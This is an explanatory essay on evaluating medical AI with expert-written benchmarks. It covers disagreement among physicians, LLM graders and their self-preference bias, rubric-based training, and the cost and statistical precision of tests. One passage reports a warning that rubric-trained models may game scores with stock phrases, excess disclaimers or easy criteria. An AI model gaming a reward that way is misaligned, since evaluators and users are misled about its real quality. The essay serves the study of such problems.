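Experts agree more when they can compare a response with something definite. In *Evaluating Large Language Model Raters for German Open-Response Clinical Questions* (Philipp, Fassbender and colleagues, 2026), ten physicians judged short answers to 200 medical flashcard questions against reference answers. On average, two physicians agreed on 84.1% of the answers, with a kappa of 0.61. They agreed much less about the difficulty of the questions, for which they had no reference.

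Buckley, Kanjee and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Clinical Judgment to Evaluate Medical AI*, compared physicians' scores on five kinds of clinical task. Agreement ranged from 67% on a 19-point rubric for diagnostic reasoning to 95% on decisions about managing patients. Scores counted as agreeing if they were close, usually within 10% of full marks. For the management cases, the researchers also added up the scores for several questions before comparing physicians, so opposite disagreements could cancel out.

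Agreement was much worse when psychiatrists rated broad qualities such as empathy. In *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback* (Jafari, Rust and colleagues, 2026), three psychiatrists scored 360 chatbot responses to invented messages about mental health. They rated eight qualities from 1 to 5, after a 90-minute session in which they discussed the scales and practised together. The intraclass correlation, which measures reliability as the share of the variation in ratings that comes from real differences between the responses, ranged from 0.09 to 0.30 for the eight qualities.

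The psychiatrists disagreed most about whether a response made the chatbot's limits clear. One gave 92% of the responses a 2, including 163 of the 170 that another psychiatrist gave a 4. In interviews, the stricter psychiatrist said a high score required an explicit reminder that the user was talking to an AI and not to a professional. The other was satisfied if the response suggested professional help and didn't claim to be therapy.

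Individual psychiatrists had a far larger effect than the 2.4% for physicians in HealthBench. A yes-or-no question about one specific requirement leaves less room for personal standards than a five-point scale for a broad quality. A panel of three is also more easily affected by one unusual member than a panel of 186. However, reliability may be low partly because the responses were similar in quality, which would leave few real differences to detect. The psychiatrists also disagreed more about responses that might encourage suicide than about those that might shame someone for symptoms of ADHD.

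Published reliability figures can look better because they describe an average of several experts. In *Large Language Models Versus Physicians in Traditional Chinese Medicine* (2026), five experts rated answers to real cases, with reliability between 0.75 and 0.94. These figures are for the average of all five. The reliability of a single expert is:

r = R / (k − (k − 1)R)

Here R is the reliability of the average and k is the number of experts. On this basis, a single expert's reliability was between 0.37 and 0.76. That is better than the psychiatrists' pooled single-rater figure of 0.27, but if a test used only one of the five experts, its reliability would be well below the published figures.

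### Disagreement in ordinary medical practice

Doctors disagree about patients as well as about chatbots. Borgohain and Mariathas cite several earlier studies:

- Pathologists' readings of breast biopsies matched the reference diagnosis 75.3% of the time, but only 48% of the time for atypia.
- In trials of the American psychiatric manual DSM-5, kappa for major depression was 0.28.
- Radiologists who assess scans for clinical trials disagree in about 30% to 40% of cases.

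These rates aren't directly comparable, because a pathologist choosing among several diagnoses has more ways to disagree than a physician answering yes or no. Even so, disagreement on 22.5% of cases doesn't suggest that HealthBench's physicians were careless or poorly qualified. Because physicians can disagree this often, test designers can't treat one physician's verdict as fact.

### Resolving disagreement by discussion or review

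One way to resolve disagreements is to have the experts discuss them. In *Analyzing LLM Reasoning to Uncover Mental Health Stigma* (2026), two clinicians rated how severe the stigma was in passages of models' reasoning. They discussed passages that called for clinical judgment if their scores differed by more than one point. They agreed on a score for most of these, and the researchers averaged the two scores for the few others. Some discussions revealed situations that the rubric didn't cover, so the researchers updated it.

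Another method is to have a senior specialist resolve disagreements. In *Agentic clinical reasoning over longitudinal myeloma records* (2026), a haematologist reviewed every question on which two annotators disagreed and recorded the kind of disagreement. Some answers differed only in wording or detail, while others would have led to different treatment. This distinction is useful because doctors don't need to debate differences in wording, such as two names for the same drug. But the final answer then depends on one person, whose opinion might also be unusual.

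Review helps most when someone has missed an error. Cecil and Freedman (2026), in *Beyond Majority Vote*, had medical professionals, students and AI researchers look for factual errors in chatbots' answers to medical questions. Where these annotators disagreed, or a language model had flagged a possible error that they missed, a medical expert reviewed that section of the answer and everyone's comments. Judged against the labels that resulted from this process, an individual annotator had found only 21% of the sections with errors. A benchmark based on the first reading would have made the chatbots look much more accurate.

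Some disagreement remained among the medical experts in the review. When two of them reviewed the same section, they agreed 81% of the time (92 of 114 sections), but Krippendorff's alpha, which corrects for chance agreement, was only 0.05. Alpha was low partly because nearly all the sections contained a suspected error, which the experts usually confirmed. The experts had also read the earlier comments before making a final decision, so a persuasive but mistaken comment could have influenced both of them.

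With more time, the psychiatrists might have agreed on how to use the scale, but discussion can't easily settle a difference in values. If the rubric required an explicit reminder that the chatbot is an AI, their scores would agree, but only because the rubric's writer had chosen a side.

### Keeping the spread of opinion in the score

Evaluators can instead treat disagreement as information. In *OpenMTB-Audit* (2026), two oncologists reviewed 50 cancer cases, and the researchers kept the oncologists' disagreements in the data instead of seeking a consensus. *How to Evaluate Medical AI* (2025) found that experts' diagnoses varied so much that a model's score could change several-fold depending on which expert served as the reference, which is a practical reason to use several opinions.

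*AcuityBench* (Linzmayer, Lin and colleagues, 2026) applies this approach to decisions about how urgently a patient needs care. Five emergency physicians, from a panel of 20, rated each of 667 cases on the four-level scale used in the study of ChatGPT Health. The physicians largely agreed on 450 cases, which the researchers scored in the usual way. For the other 217, about a third, the researchers compared all five physicians' ratings with the answers a model gave when asked five times.

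No model closely matched the physicians' opinions on the disputed cases, and the models' answers usually varied less than the physicians' did. A consensus label can also mean little. In a further expert review of 20 of the most disputed cases, the reviewing physician agreed with the original panel's middle rating in only six.

How to score a disputed case is a separate problem. Suppose three of five physicians would have a patient seen within two days, and two would send the patient to an emergency department. There are at least three ways to score the models' answers:

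| Scoring rule | Always "within two days" | Always "emergency" | "Within two days" three times, "emergency" twice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Match the majority | 100% | 0% | 60% |
| Credit equal to the share of physicians who agree | 60% | 40% | 52% |
| Match the spread of opinion | Partial match | Weaker match | Perfect match |

The majority rule gives no credit for advice that two out of five specialists would have given. If models are instead scored on matching the spread of specialists' answers, the model that scores best gives the same patient different advice on different days. This could be a good way to test whether a model recognises uncertainty, but it is a poor way to judge advice. Partial credit avoids both problems, and medical educators already use it in script concordance questions. It still treats sending a patient home with a dangerous condition and sending one to hospital unnecessarily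 as equally bad, although the first may do more harm.

Preserving the range of expert opinion also requires enough experts to measure it. Five opinions give a rough picture, but most HealthBench cases have only two, which can show only agreement or an even split. If physicians disagree because the question leaves out a child's age, preserving their disagreement also preserves the flaw in the question. It makes more sense to supply the missing facts first and keep the differences that remain.

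A simpler option is to report scores separately for cases where experts agree and cases where they disagree. *The Illusion of AI Expertise Under Uncertainty* (2026) argues that when the correct labels are very uncertain, an expert may score no better than someone who labels at random. A model's low score on such cases would then be weak evidence about its ability, and much less worrying than a low score on cases where experts agree.

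### Whose expertise the score represents

Even when all the experts on a panel agree, experts from another country or specialty, or with more or less experience, might disagree with them. All 20 emergency physicians in AcuityBench work in the same department at Columbia University. Family doctors, who see many more mild illnesses, might have chosen less urgent care for some of the same patients. Buckley and colleagues point out that many studies rely on a few physicians from one institution or specialty, so another panel may not reproduce the results. In ClinConsensus, 80 of the 90 physicians in one group were still in training, while the other group had no trainees.

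The correct answer can depend on the country, because treatment and regulation differ. Under the general criteria that guided ClinConsensus's rubric writers, a model should use Chinese guidelines first, then East Asian and other Asian ones, then guidelines from elsewhere, and it shouldn't recommend drugs that China's regulator hasn't approved. These rules are reasonable for patients in China, but a response that follows American guidelines could lose points even if it would be correct in the United States. HealthBench is less tied to one health system because its panel is international. But where standards differ, members of a mixed panel may disagree even though each is right about practice in their own country.

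Some researchers want to base criteria on published guidelines instead of individual opinion. *GAPS* (2025) criticises HealthBench because physicians wrote and weighted its criteria without formally linking them to medical evidence. *An evidence-traceable benchmark of clinical reasoning in large language models* (2026) links each medical criterion to a specific passage in a guideline, textbook or similar document. It can also record the document's version, region and strength of evidence, so readers can see whose standard the test applies.

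Physicians' criteria may already follow guidelines more closely than this criticism suggests. *Position* (2026) compares 1,135 criteria from HealthBench Professional with guidelines. A language model did most of the matching, and the researchers checked its work. Of the 985 criteria about clinical matters, guidelines supported 881 (89%), contradicted 28 and did not cover 67. For the remaining nine, the guidelines reported a lack of evidence or consensus.

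Guidelines can't fully replace expert judgment. A guideline may support a criterion without showing how many points the criterion should be worth, and panels of experts write the guidelines too. Jafari and colleagues also note that mental health guidelines are meant for clinicians who treat patients over time and don't translate directly to rating a single chatbot response. For example, they contain little that would settle whether a psychiatrist is right to want a reminder in every response that the chatbot is an AI.

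## Can a language model replace the expert as grader or test writer?

ClinConsensus has 2,500 cases with 30 rubric criteria each, so grading one model takes 75,000 verdicts. At half a minute per verdict, a physician would need 625 hours and would have to start again with every new model. Most developers of rubric-based tests therefore have experts write or approve the criteria once and use a language model to apply them. They can also run the same grader on models released months apart, which is hard to arrange with a panel of physicians.

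### From a criterion to a score

MedRealMM, the test built from online consultations at JD Health, has a case about athlete's foot. A language model drafted one criterion, worth 8 points, that required advice on both the length of treatment and daily care. A physician asked for it to be split, so it became two criteria worth 5 and 3 points.

Suppose a model tells the patient to use an antifungal cream for two weeks and keep the feet dry. The grader receives the patient's details, the conversation, the reply and a single criterion. It returns a short explanation and a verdict, then does the same for the next criterion.

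| | Length of treatment | Daily care |
|---|---|---|
| Criterion | Says that treatment usually takes 2–4 weeks, plus 1–2 weeks after symptoms disappear | Gives at least one piece of advice, such as keeping the feet dry |
| Verdict | Not met, because the reply doesn't say to continue after symptoms disappear | Met |
| Points | 0 of 5 | 3 of 3 |

The reply earns 3 of the 8 points. It would have earned none under the original criterion, because Zhou and colleagues instruct the grader to award points for a combined criterion only if the reply meets every part of it.

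The grader has a narrower job than a doctor reviewing the same reply. It is instructed to check the reply against the criterion and use no outside knowledge beyond medical common sense. If the criterion is wrong, the grader will probably repeat the mistake. A false statement that no criterion covers does not lower the reply's score.

### How closely model graders match physicians

OpenAI compared the verdicts of HealthBench's grader, GPT-4.1, with physicians' verdicts on the same responses. *EvidenceAgentBench* (Gumus, 2026) reports that the grader reached a macro-F1 of 0.709. The physicians' disagreement rate implies a macro-F1 of about 0.68 between two physicians. *Health-SCORE* (Yang, Janghorbani et al., 2026) reports that GPT-4.1 did at least as well as the average physician in five of the seven themes and never ranked in the bottom third.

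MedHELM, a set of 121 medical tasks that clinicians validated, uses a panel of language models to grade answers. The panel agreed with clinicians slightly more than clinicians agreed with each other (Gumus reports intraclass correlations of 0.47 and 0.43), but both figures are low.

Zhou and colleagues had a panel of physicians and three model graders mark Claude Opus 4.7's replies to 200 cases, using the same 1,797 criteria:

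| Grader | Score given to Claude | Agreement with physicians (AC1) |
|---|---|---|
| Physicians | 59.5% | |
| Kimi K2.5 | 52.7% | 0.83 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 52.0% | 0.82 |
| GPT-5 | 49.3% | 0.81 |

Gwet's AC1 has the same form as kappa but estimates chance agreement differently:

AC1 = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ), where pₑ = 2π(1 − π)

Here π is the average share of criteria that the two graders mark as met. When nearly all criteria get the same verdict, AC1 can stay high while kappa falls. For example, if two graders agree on 90% of criteria and each marks 10% as met, AC1 is 0.88 and kappa is 0.44. The figures in the table are therefore not comparable with the kappas for HealthBench or ClinConsensus.

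GPT-5 agreed with the physicians less on criteria that earn points (AC1 of 0.77) than on those that describe faults (0.92). Some of this gap may come from AC1 itself, which would be higher for faults if most replies avoided them. But the physicians also gave credit more readily than any of the models. The three models agreed more closely with one another (0.87 to 0.89) than with the physicians, so a majority vote among them would probably also have been too strict.

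### Showing the grader what experts decided

Showing a model grader an example of experts' marking can bring its grading closer to theirs. ShotJudge, the method in *Xpertbench*, does this for every task. Experts mark GPT-5's response without knowing which model wrote it and explain each verdict, and senior experts check their work. Gemini 2.5 Pro then receives the task, the rubric and the marked GPT-5 response, and grades another model's response in the same way.

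In ByteDance's test, the grader and the experts preferred the same response 52 percentage points more often than they preferred opposite ones. If there were no ties, they agreed 76% of the time. ByteDance says this is much better than grading without examples, but doesn't report how often the grader agreed with experts without them, or how often two experts agree. The method also needs expert marking for every task, so ByteDance has used it on only 245 of the 1,346 tasks.

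Zheng and colleagues instead trained a grader. They gave Qwen3-8B, a small model, about 52,000 of the physicians' verdicts on responses from 12 models, then tested it on responses from 11 others. The table shows each grader's macro-F1 against the two groups of physicians in ClinConsensus, whose agreement with each other averaged 0.772:

| Grader | Against group 1 | Against group 2 |
|---|---|---|
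| GPT-5.1 | 0.779 | 0.738 |
| Qwen3-8B, before training | 0.782 | 0.771 |
| Qwen3-8B, after training | 0.844 | 0.808 |

The trained grader agreed with each group better than the groups agreed with each other. This may be partly because Zheng and colleagues split the training and test data by model, not by case. The grader could have learned how physicians interpret a particular criterion and then been tested on that same criterion. This would help it grade new models on ClinConsensus, but it might do worse on new cases.

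### Why matching physicians is weak evidence of accuracy

GPT-5.1 scored almost as high on macro-F1 as a second group of physicians when grading ClinConsensus. But it marked only 37% of criteria as met, while the two groups of physicians marked 51% and 54%. Agreement scores alone would not show that using GPT-5.1 as the grader lowered the average result by 14 to 17 points.

Physicians' disagreements partly cancel out over thousands of verdicts because some physicians are too strict on a given case and others too lenient. A model grader that gives no credit for advice that is only implied repeats the same mistake, so grading more responses doesn't reduce the error.

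There is also a problem with using a physician's verdict as the standard. Suppose that every criterion has a correct verdict and that a physician gives it with probability p. If a grader is correct with probability g and its mistakes are independent of the physician's, they agree with probability:

agreement = pg + (1 − p)(1 − g)

If each physician is right 80% of the time (p = 0.8), two physicians agree 68% of the time. A grader with the same accuracy also agrees with a physician 68% of the time, and a perfect grader does so only 80% of the time. If a grader agreed with physicians as often as they agree with each other, that would show it is right about 80% of the time.

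The result is even less informative if the mistakes are not independent. For example, a grader could be right only 70% of the time, making every mistake the physician makes plus some of its own. It would then agree with the physician 90% of the time, more often than a perfect grader would. This could happen if both tend to mark fluent but wrong statements as correct.

A better test is to give the grader solutions whose errors are already known. *FindTheFlaws* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2025) contains long solutions to problems in medicine, mathematics, science, coding and the constructed language Lojban. Experts confirmed that each solution was correct or marked where it went wrong, so researchers can check whether a model finds the real error as well as whether it rejects the solution. Experts did better than the best models of the time on some of these tasks.

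Some grading errors are easier to find. Gumus, who tested AI agents on 65 questions about medical evidence, sent the grader empty answers, which should not have met any criterion. On 14 of the first 30 questions, the grader treated the empty answer as a refusal and applied the penalty for refusing, so Gumus reworded that criterion. In a pilot, the grader also missed some citations to sources the agent had never retrieved and wrongly flagged others that it had retrieved, so a program now checks this.

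Even two graders that nearly always agree can rank models differently. Gumus's main grader and a second from another model family agreed on 94% of about 8,000 decisions. But in a sample of 169 answers, the second grader penalised 43% for citing an irrelevant source, while the main grader penalised 1%. The penalty subtracts 4 points on rubrics with 10 to 12 points available. When the agents could find the relevant review, the main grader's scores were too close to rank any pair of agents, but the second grader's scores were far enough apart to rank three pairs. When Gumus left the penalty out, neither grader's scores could rank any pair.

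The graders may have disagreed about what the criterion meant, since a source can be relevant to a question without directly supporting the answer. Physicians had not yet graded the answers when Gumus published these results, so it isn't known which grader they would have agreed with more. Gumus also cites WellnessBench, where switching graders changed the pass rates of three of four models by 9 to 22 percentage points.

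### Choosing the better response without a rubric

Model graders may do worse at broad judgments that would normally call for a specialist. Szymanski, Ziems and colleagues (2024), in *Limitations of the LLM-as-a-Judge Approach for Evaluating LLM Outputs*, asked ten dietitians and ten clinical psychologists to compare pairs of responses to 25 questions in their field. GPT-4, now an old model, compared the same pairs.

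| Field | GPT-4 and experts | GPT-4 told to act as an expert, and experts | Experts with one another |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dietetics | 64% | 68% | 75% |
| Mental health | 60% | 64% | 72% |

Random choices would agree 50% of the time. Telling GPT-4 to act as an expert raised agreement by four points in both fields, a difference of one question out of 25 that could easily be luck.

In the explanations, GPT-4 tended to treat more detailed responses as clearer, while the experts often preferred short ones that a client could follow. GPT-4 also missed harmful advice. One dietitian objected that a response failed to warn a person with diabetes about the dangers of a ketogenic diet. A psychologist called another response harmful because it suggested a likely diagnosis from a couple of vague symptoms. A rubric could include a criterion for each of these faults, but someone with the relevant training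 would have to think of the criteria first.

These results are consistent with the better ones for rubrics. When a grader checks whether a reply mentions a two-week course of treatment, the person who wrote the criterion has already decided that the length of treatment matters. GPT-4 had to determine what mattered in order to choose the better response overall.

### Models as writers of questions and rubrics

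A model that writes the rubric also has to decide what matters, but it can take some of those decisions from a published guideline. *GAPS* starts with an American guideline on lung cancer and follows its references back three steps. Language models write questions from this material. For each question, an AI agent then prepares the rubric:

1. It restates the question in terms of the patients, the treatment, the alternative and the outcome.
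2. It searches the guideline first, then systematic reviews, trials and weaker evidence.
3. It writes an answer that notes how strong the evidence is.
4. It turns the answer into criteria, with three levels of importance for what a response should include and separate levels of severity for errors.

The published set has 92 questions and 1,691 criteria. One critical error, such as recommending a drug that is unsafe for the patient, reduces the score for the whole response to zero.

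Clinicians preferred more than half of the automated questions to human-written versions, even with ties counted in favour of the human versions. *GAPS* also reports 90% agreement with five senior clinicians and a kappa of 0.77. The abstract presents these figures as evidence for the questions, but according to the methods section they measure agreement on grading. Under either interpretation, the figures don't show that the rubrics contain what a lung cancer specialist would have included.

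The method depends on the guideline addressing the question. Only seven of the 92 questions concern cases where the evidence is incomplete or conflicting. An example would be how to manage a small lung nodule during pregnancy. A specialist's judgment is most valuable in these cases, and the agent has the least material for writing a rubric.

Yang and colleagues at Optum AI took the physician-written rubrics for health data tasks in HealthBench and used software to group criteria with similar meanings. For example, one criterion might require a summary to preserve the patient's details, while another penalises invented laboratory results. Both become a general criterion about staying faithful to the evidence. Domain experts revised the groups, which left 29 general criteria. For each new prompt, a model selects the relevant ones, so a criterion about the structure of clinical notes doesn't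 affect the grade of an answer about a diagnosis.

They also ran one of the few direct comparisons of model-written and physician-written rubrics. They trained two Qwen3 models to produce responses that scored well on different kinds of rubric, then graded the resulting models with physicians' rubrics. Training on the 29 general criteria gave better results than training on criteria that GPT-4.1 had written for each prompt. On new conversations of the same type, training on the general criteria worked almost as well as training on the physicians' original rubrics.

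GPT-4.1 is an old model, and a current one might write better criteria. The physicians' rubrics and the general criteria derived from them had an advantage, because the main test used rubrics from the same source. But the general criteria also did best on CSEDB, a Chinese medical test with different tasks and a different kind of rubric.

This experiment compares rubrics as training material. It doesn't show whether existing models would get the same scores or ranking under a model-written rubric as under a physician-written one. To find out, researchers would have to grade the same responses with both rubrics, using the same grader.

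Neither method removes the experts entirely. Specialists wrote the lung cancer guideline, and physicians wrote the criteria that Yang and colleagues generalised. The models reduced the amount of new writing needed, but they relied on existing expert judgments.

### Graders from the same family as the model they mark

Language models can favour their own answers. Gumus avoids this by never using a model as both grader and test-taker, but a grader might still favour another model from the same developer, because the two models may write in a similar style.

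A grader can be strict and still be biased. In this invented example, physicians consider two models equally good:

| Model being marked | Physicians' score | Model grader's score | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| From the grader's family | 60% | 54% | −6 |
| From another family | 60% | 48% | −12 |

The grader marks both models down but gives the one from its own family a six-point advantage. Detecting this requires physicians' verdicts on responses from several model families. Zhou and colleagues' check can't detect it because the physicians and all three graders marked only Claude's replies. Zheng and colleagues did collect this kind of data, with physicians' verdicts on responses from 11 models.

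Gemini 2.5 Pro, the grader in XpertBench, did not obviously favour itself: it gave itself the lowest score of the 14 models, 38.2%. But a neutral grader might have scored it even lower, and the result is little evidence of how it treated newer Gemini models.

A model that drafts the rubric can also introduce bias, because it may list the points it would have made itself. Claude Opus 4.7 drafted MedRealMM's rubrics and scored highest of five models compared on 200 cases. But it may have been the best of the five anyway, and physicians revised its drafts. In XpertBench, Claude Opus 4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro both drafted rubrics, and models from the two families scored very differently. Drafting the rubric therefore doesn't guarantee a high score, but neither test measures how much it helps.

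### Training on the rubrics that later test a model

Developers can use rubrics to train models as well as to test them. In the method used by Yang and colleagues, the model writes several responses to each prompt, and a grader scores them:

reward = (desirable criteria met − faults committed) / number of criteria selected

If the grader selects five criteria and a response meets three desirable ones but has one fault, the reward is (3 − 1)/5, or 0.4. Training then makes the model more likely to produce responses like those with the highest rewards. Because every criterion counts equally, a dangerous error lowers the reward by the same amount as a minor one.

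This can teach useful habits, such as asking for missing information, but it can also teach the model to raise its score without improving its answers. Yang and colleagues warn that a model might use stock phrases, add too many disclaimers, or concentrate on criteria that are easy to detect and neglect important ones that are harder to detect. Their trained models didn't write longer responses, which rules out added length as a shortcut but not the others.

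Putting the criteria in a model's prompt can raise its score. Yang and colleagues did this with their general criteria, using models they had not trained. On HealthBench's health data tasks, GPT-5 scored 48.6% with all 29 criteria in its prompt and 59.7% with only the relevant ones, although its medical knowledge was the same both times. Better instructions can make a response more useful to a patient, but the resulting score isn't comparable with that of a model that had to work out what to include.

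Training on one set of cases can also raise scores on others if their rubrics overlap. In ClinConsensus, about 42% of the criteria appear in only one case, and the rest recur. Models met 60% of the recurring general criteria, such as those about communication and disclaimers, but only 39% of the criteria about the medical content of a particular case. If general criteria made up 30% of a rubric, a model that went from meeting 60% of them to meeting all of them would gain about 12 points without learning any medicine.

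Zheng and colleagues have published 900 cases with their rubrics and plan to release the trained grader, so other researchers can check and reuse their work. A developer could also train a model on both. Keeping the other 1,600 cases private only partly protects against this, because many of the general criteria are the same as in the published cases.

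## What does an expert-written test cost, and what does the money buy?

A model grader makes marking cheaper, but most of the other work still takes specialists' time. Organisers have to recruit specialists to write the tasks and get others to check the answers. Some also pay for a human baseline or for experts to grade responses, and mistakes found after release cost more to repair. Organisers rarely publish full budgets, but published hours, prizes and wages give a rough idea of the cost.

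### The parts of the bill

*GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025) gives unusually detailed figures for OpenAI's test of professional work. OpenAI collected 1,320 tasks from professionals in 44 occupations, who needed at least four years' experience and had to pass a video interview, a background check and a quiz. For each task, a professional supplied a request and the finished work, so writing the task also produced the human baseline.

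Patwardhan and colleagues say they paid the experts well, but not how much. They value each task by multiplying the hours it takes by the median hourly wage for the occupation, though they note that people this experienced probably earn more. The average task is worth $391, but half are worth less than $150, and the largest, which takes 605 hours, is worth about $32,000.

The same wages give a rough bill:

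| Work | Amount | Cost at median wages |
|---|---|---|
| Doing the tasks | 1,320 tasks, 8.6 hours each on average | $517,000 |
| Reviewing the tasks | About 6,600 reviews | $568,000, if a review takes as long as a grading |
| Grading one model on the 220 public tasks | 1,980 comparisons with the professional's work | $170,000 |

The grading is expensive because each model attempted every public task three times and three experts judged each attempt. An expert's first grading of a task took 109 minutes on average, or $86 of the expert's time. Later gradings of the same task were probably quicker, and experts could rank several models' work together, so an estimate of $170,000 per model is probably too high. Even at half that cost, grading six models would cost about as much as producing all 1,320 tasks.

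Much of the time spent on GPQA went into checking the questions. Three people from outside the question's field attempted each of the 448 questions. At more than 35 minutes per attempt, this step alone took over 780 hours.

Medical tests can need just as much checking. The NOHARM study had only 100 cases but needed 12,747 ratings, because three physicians rated each of 4,249 possible actions. At one minute per rating, that would take about 212 hours.

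For FrontierMath, Epoch AI reportedly offered writers $300 to $1,000 per problem, depending on quality. At those rates, 300 problems would cost $90,000 to $300,000. A human baseline cost much less because it covered little of the test. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath competition* offered each participant $150 for four and a half hours of work, and the top performers a share of $10,000 in prizes. With 40 participants, the total would be $16,000.

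Participants could attempt only a few problems in four and a half hours. A baseline in which one mathematician spent eight hours on each of 300 problems, at $50 an hour, would cost $120,000. That work would also check the answer keys, as similar work did in GPQA.

Epoch AI economised on this kind of checking. Reviewers looked at every problem, but *FrontierMath* (Besiroglu, Glazer and Falkman Olsson, 2024) reports a second review only for a random sample. That review found errors in about 5% of the sampled problems, while the later audit put the error rate at 42%.

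### The $200 question

Humanity's Last Exam had a prize pool of $500,000, an average of $200 for each of its 2,500 public questions. According to *A benchmark of expert-level academic questions to assess AI capabilities*, the organisers offered $5,000 for each of the top 50 questions and $500 for each of the next 500. Half of the money therefore went to 50 questions, and at least 1,950 public questions won nothing. Their writers worked for co-authorship of the paper. An organiser who can't offer co-authorship would probably have to pay more than $200 per question.

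The prizes also don't include the cost of review. The reviewers had graduate degrees and came from Outlier, Scale AI's platform for expert contractors, according to Scale AI's leaderboard page for the exam. About 13,000 submissions reached human review, more than five for every question in the public test, and each received one to three reviews in the first round. If each review took 15 minutes and reviewers earned $50 an hour, the first round would have cost between $162,500 and $487,500, or $65 to $195 per public question.

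Fixing errors added to this cost. The organisers ran a bug bounty, which rewards people for reporting errors, until March 2025, and replaced some of the questions they removed with ones from a reserve. FutureHouse and Alibaba bore part of the cost too, since they had their own specialists re-check the answers. The $200 doesn't include that work.

### What more questions buy

A larger test gives a more precise score. If a model answers a share p of n questions correctly, the 95% margin of error is approximately:

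margin = 1.96 × √(p(1 − p) / n)

The margin is widest when p is 50%:

| Questions | Margin near a score of 50% | Prize money at $200 per question |
|---|---|---|
| 70 | ±11.7 points | $14,000 |
| 200 | ±6.9 points | $40,000 |
| 500 | ±4.4 points | $100,000 |
| 2,500 | ±2.0 points | $500,000 |

Halving the margin of error takes four times as many questions. Going from 200 questions to 500 costs $60,000 and narrows the margin by about 2.5 points. Narrowing it by a similar amount again costs another $400,000. CritPt, the physics test, has about 70 problems and GPQA Diamond has 198, so small differences between models on either test could easily be due to chance.

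A large test can still be imprecise about a single subject. Engineering makes up 4% of Humanity's Last Exam, or about 100 questions, so a score near 50% would have a margin of ±10 points. The margin for mathematics, which makes up 41%, would be about ±3 points.

Even with all 2,500 questions, the exam couldn't separate some leading models. In August 2025, the organisers' leaderboard put three models with scores from 19.2% to 21.6% in joint second place. The leaderboard ranks one model above another only if their margins of error don't overlap. This is stricter than necessary because the models answer the same questions, so the precision of a comparison depends on how often one model is right and the other wrong. If that happens on a share d of the n questions and the scores are close, the margin of error for the difference is about 1.96 × √(d / n). If d is 20%, the margin is ±6.2 points for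 200 questions and ±1.8 for 2,500.

These margins account only for chance in the choice of questions, not for mistakes in the answer key. Adding questions of the same quality won't reduce the error those mistakes cause.

Grading the same tasks repeatedly adds less precision than grading new ones. GDPval has nine comparisons per task, or 1,980 per model, and a model that fails a task once will often fail it again. If the comparisons were independent, the margin of error would be ±2.2 points. If the correlation between results on the same task were 0.3, it would be about ±4 points.

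### One label on many items, or several on a few

Organisers who pay people to label data can similarly collect one label for each of many items, or several for each of fewer items and take a majority vote. *Don't Label Twice* (Dorner and Hardt, 2024) shows that one label per item is usually better for finding out which of two models is more accurate. Its theorem is about binary classifiers, which sort items into two groups, such as harmful and harmless messages.

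Suppose that one classifier is right 75% of the time and another 70%. Each labeller is right 80% of the time, all mistakes are independent, and the budget covers 1,500 labels. The chance that the better classifier gets the higher score is approximately:

| Labels per item | Items | Accuracy of the majority label | Chance of ranking the two correctly |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,500 | 80% | 97% |
| 3 | 500 | 90% | 91% |
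| 5 | 300 | 94% | 88% |

Voting makes the labels more accurate, but it leaves fewer items on which the two classifiers disagree, and only those items can separate them.

If q is the accuracy of a label and ε is the true gap between the classifiers, the expected gap on the test is (2q − 1)ε. Wrong labels shrink the gap but don't reverse it. For n items, a standard bound limits the chance that the better classifier fails to come out ahead:

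chance of failure ≤ e^(−n(2q − 1)²ε² / 2)

With m labels per item, n falls by a factor of m. To make up for that in the bound, voting has to raise 2q − 1 by a factor of at least √m. Voting with three labels raises it by a factor of 1 + 2q(1 − q), which is at most 1.5. That is less than √3, about 1.73, so in this bound a three-label vote never makes up for the smaller n.

The bound alone doesn't prove the claim, because the true chances could be well below it. Dorner and Hardt prove the claim for large enough budgets using Cramér's theorem, a sharper result about rare events. For smaller budgets, they checked more than four billion combinations of values numerically, and one label was consistently better.

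The result depends on several assumptions:

- Labellers make their mistakes on an item independently, and each label is more likely to be right than wrong.
- Labels are at least as accurate on items that only the better classifier gets right as on items that only the worse one gets right.
- The improvement from voting doesn't systematically favour the better classifier.
- Items cost little before anyone labels them.
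- The aim is to rank the classifiers, not to measure exactly how accurate each one is.

The assumption about cost often fails for expert-written tests, because professional tasks cost money to write, while messages from a website are nearly free. If labels are 80% accurate and an item costs as much to write as c labels, then by the same bound, three labels per item are better than one when c is more than about 1.7. A GDPval task costs about as much to write as four and a half gradings, not counting its reviews. Dorner and Hardt's theorem doesn't strictly cover comparisons of written work, but the calculation suggests that OpenAI was right to have several experts grade each task.

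### When labellers share a model's mistake

A misconception can break the assumptions in a more damaging way. Suppose that only the better model is right on 15% of the items and only the worse model on 10%, so the true gap is 5 points. Many labellers share a misconception with the worse model. Their labels are therefore only 70% accurate on the items that only the better model gets right, but 95% accurate on those that only the worse model gets right. The expected gap on the test is:

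(2 × 0.70 − 1) × 15 − (2 × 0.95 − 1) × 10 = 6 − 9 = −3 points

The worse model comes out 3 points ahead, and adding more items makes this wrong result more certain. With seven labels per item, the majority would be right 87% and almost 100% of the time, and the better model would lead by about 1 point.

Voting stops helping if most labellers hold the misconception. If labels were only 40% accurate on the items that only the better model gets right, the worse model would lead by 12 points with one label per item, and by almost 25 with a very large vote. In that case, the money has to go to different labellers, such as specialists who don't hold the misconception. Most of the lay readers who judged whether a chatbot was endorsing a poster's view may have held one, since they still missed many cases when their votes were combined.

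If both models share the misconception equally, they give the same wrong answers and their ranking doesn't change. But both scores will be too high, and the test won't reveal the shared weakness.

Dorner and Hardt recommend first collecting several labels per item on a small sample, to find out where labellers disagree and whether the instructions are clear. They add that organisers may need to match items to people with the relevant expertise, which costs less than having specialists label everything. But disagreement won't reveal a misconception that all the labellers share, so they should include specialists from the start.

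### How long a test stays useful

A difficult test also loses value as models improve. These are the highest scores on Humanity's Last Exam:

| Date | Highest score |
|---|---|
| Early 2025 | 13.4% |
| August 2025 | 25.3% (GPT-5) |
| Early 2026 | About 38% |
| August 2026 | 55.5% (Claude Fable 5) |

The last figure comes from Artificial Analysis' *Humanity's Last Exam Benchmark Leaderboard*, which covers only the 2,158 text-only questions, so it isn't strictly comparable with GPT-5's score on all 2,500. Stronger models have come out since.

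Scores can also change without any change in the model. *Claude's Benchmark Problems* reports that Claude Fable 5 scored 53% when it was new, even though it refused to answer 9% of the questions. In August, Artificial Analysis (2026) upgraded its grader models and reported slightly higher scores across the updated tests, which may explain some of Claude Fable 5's rise to 55.5%.

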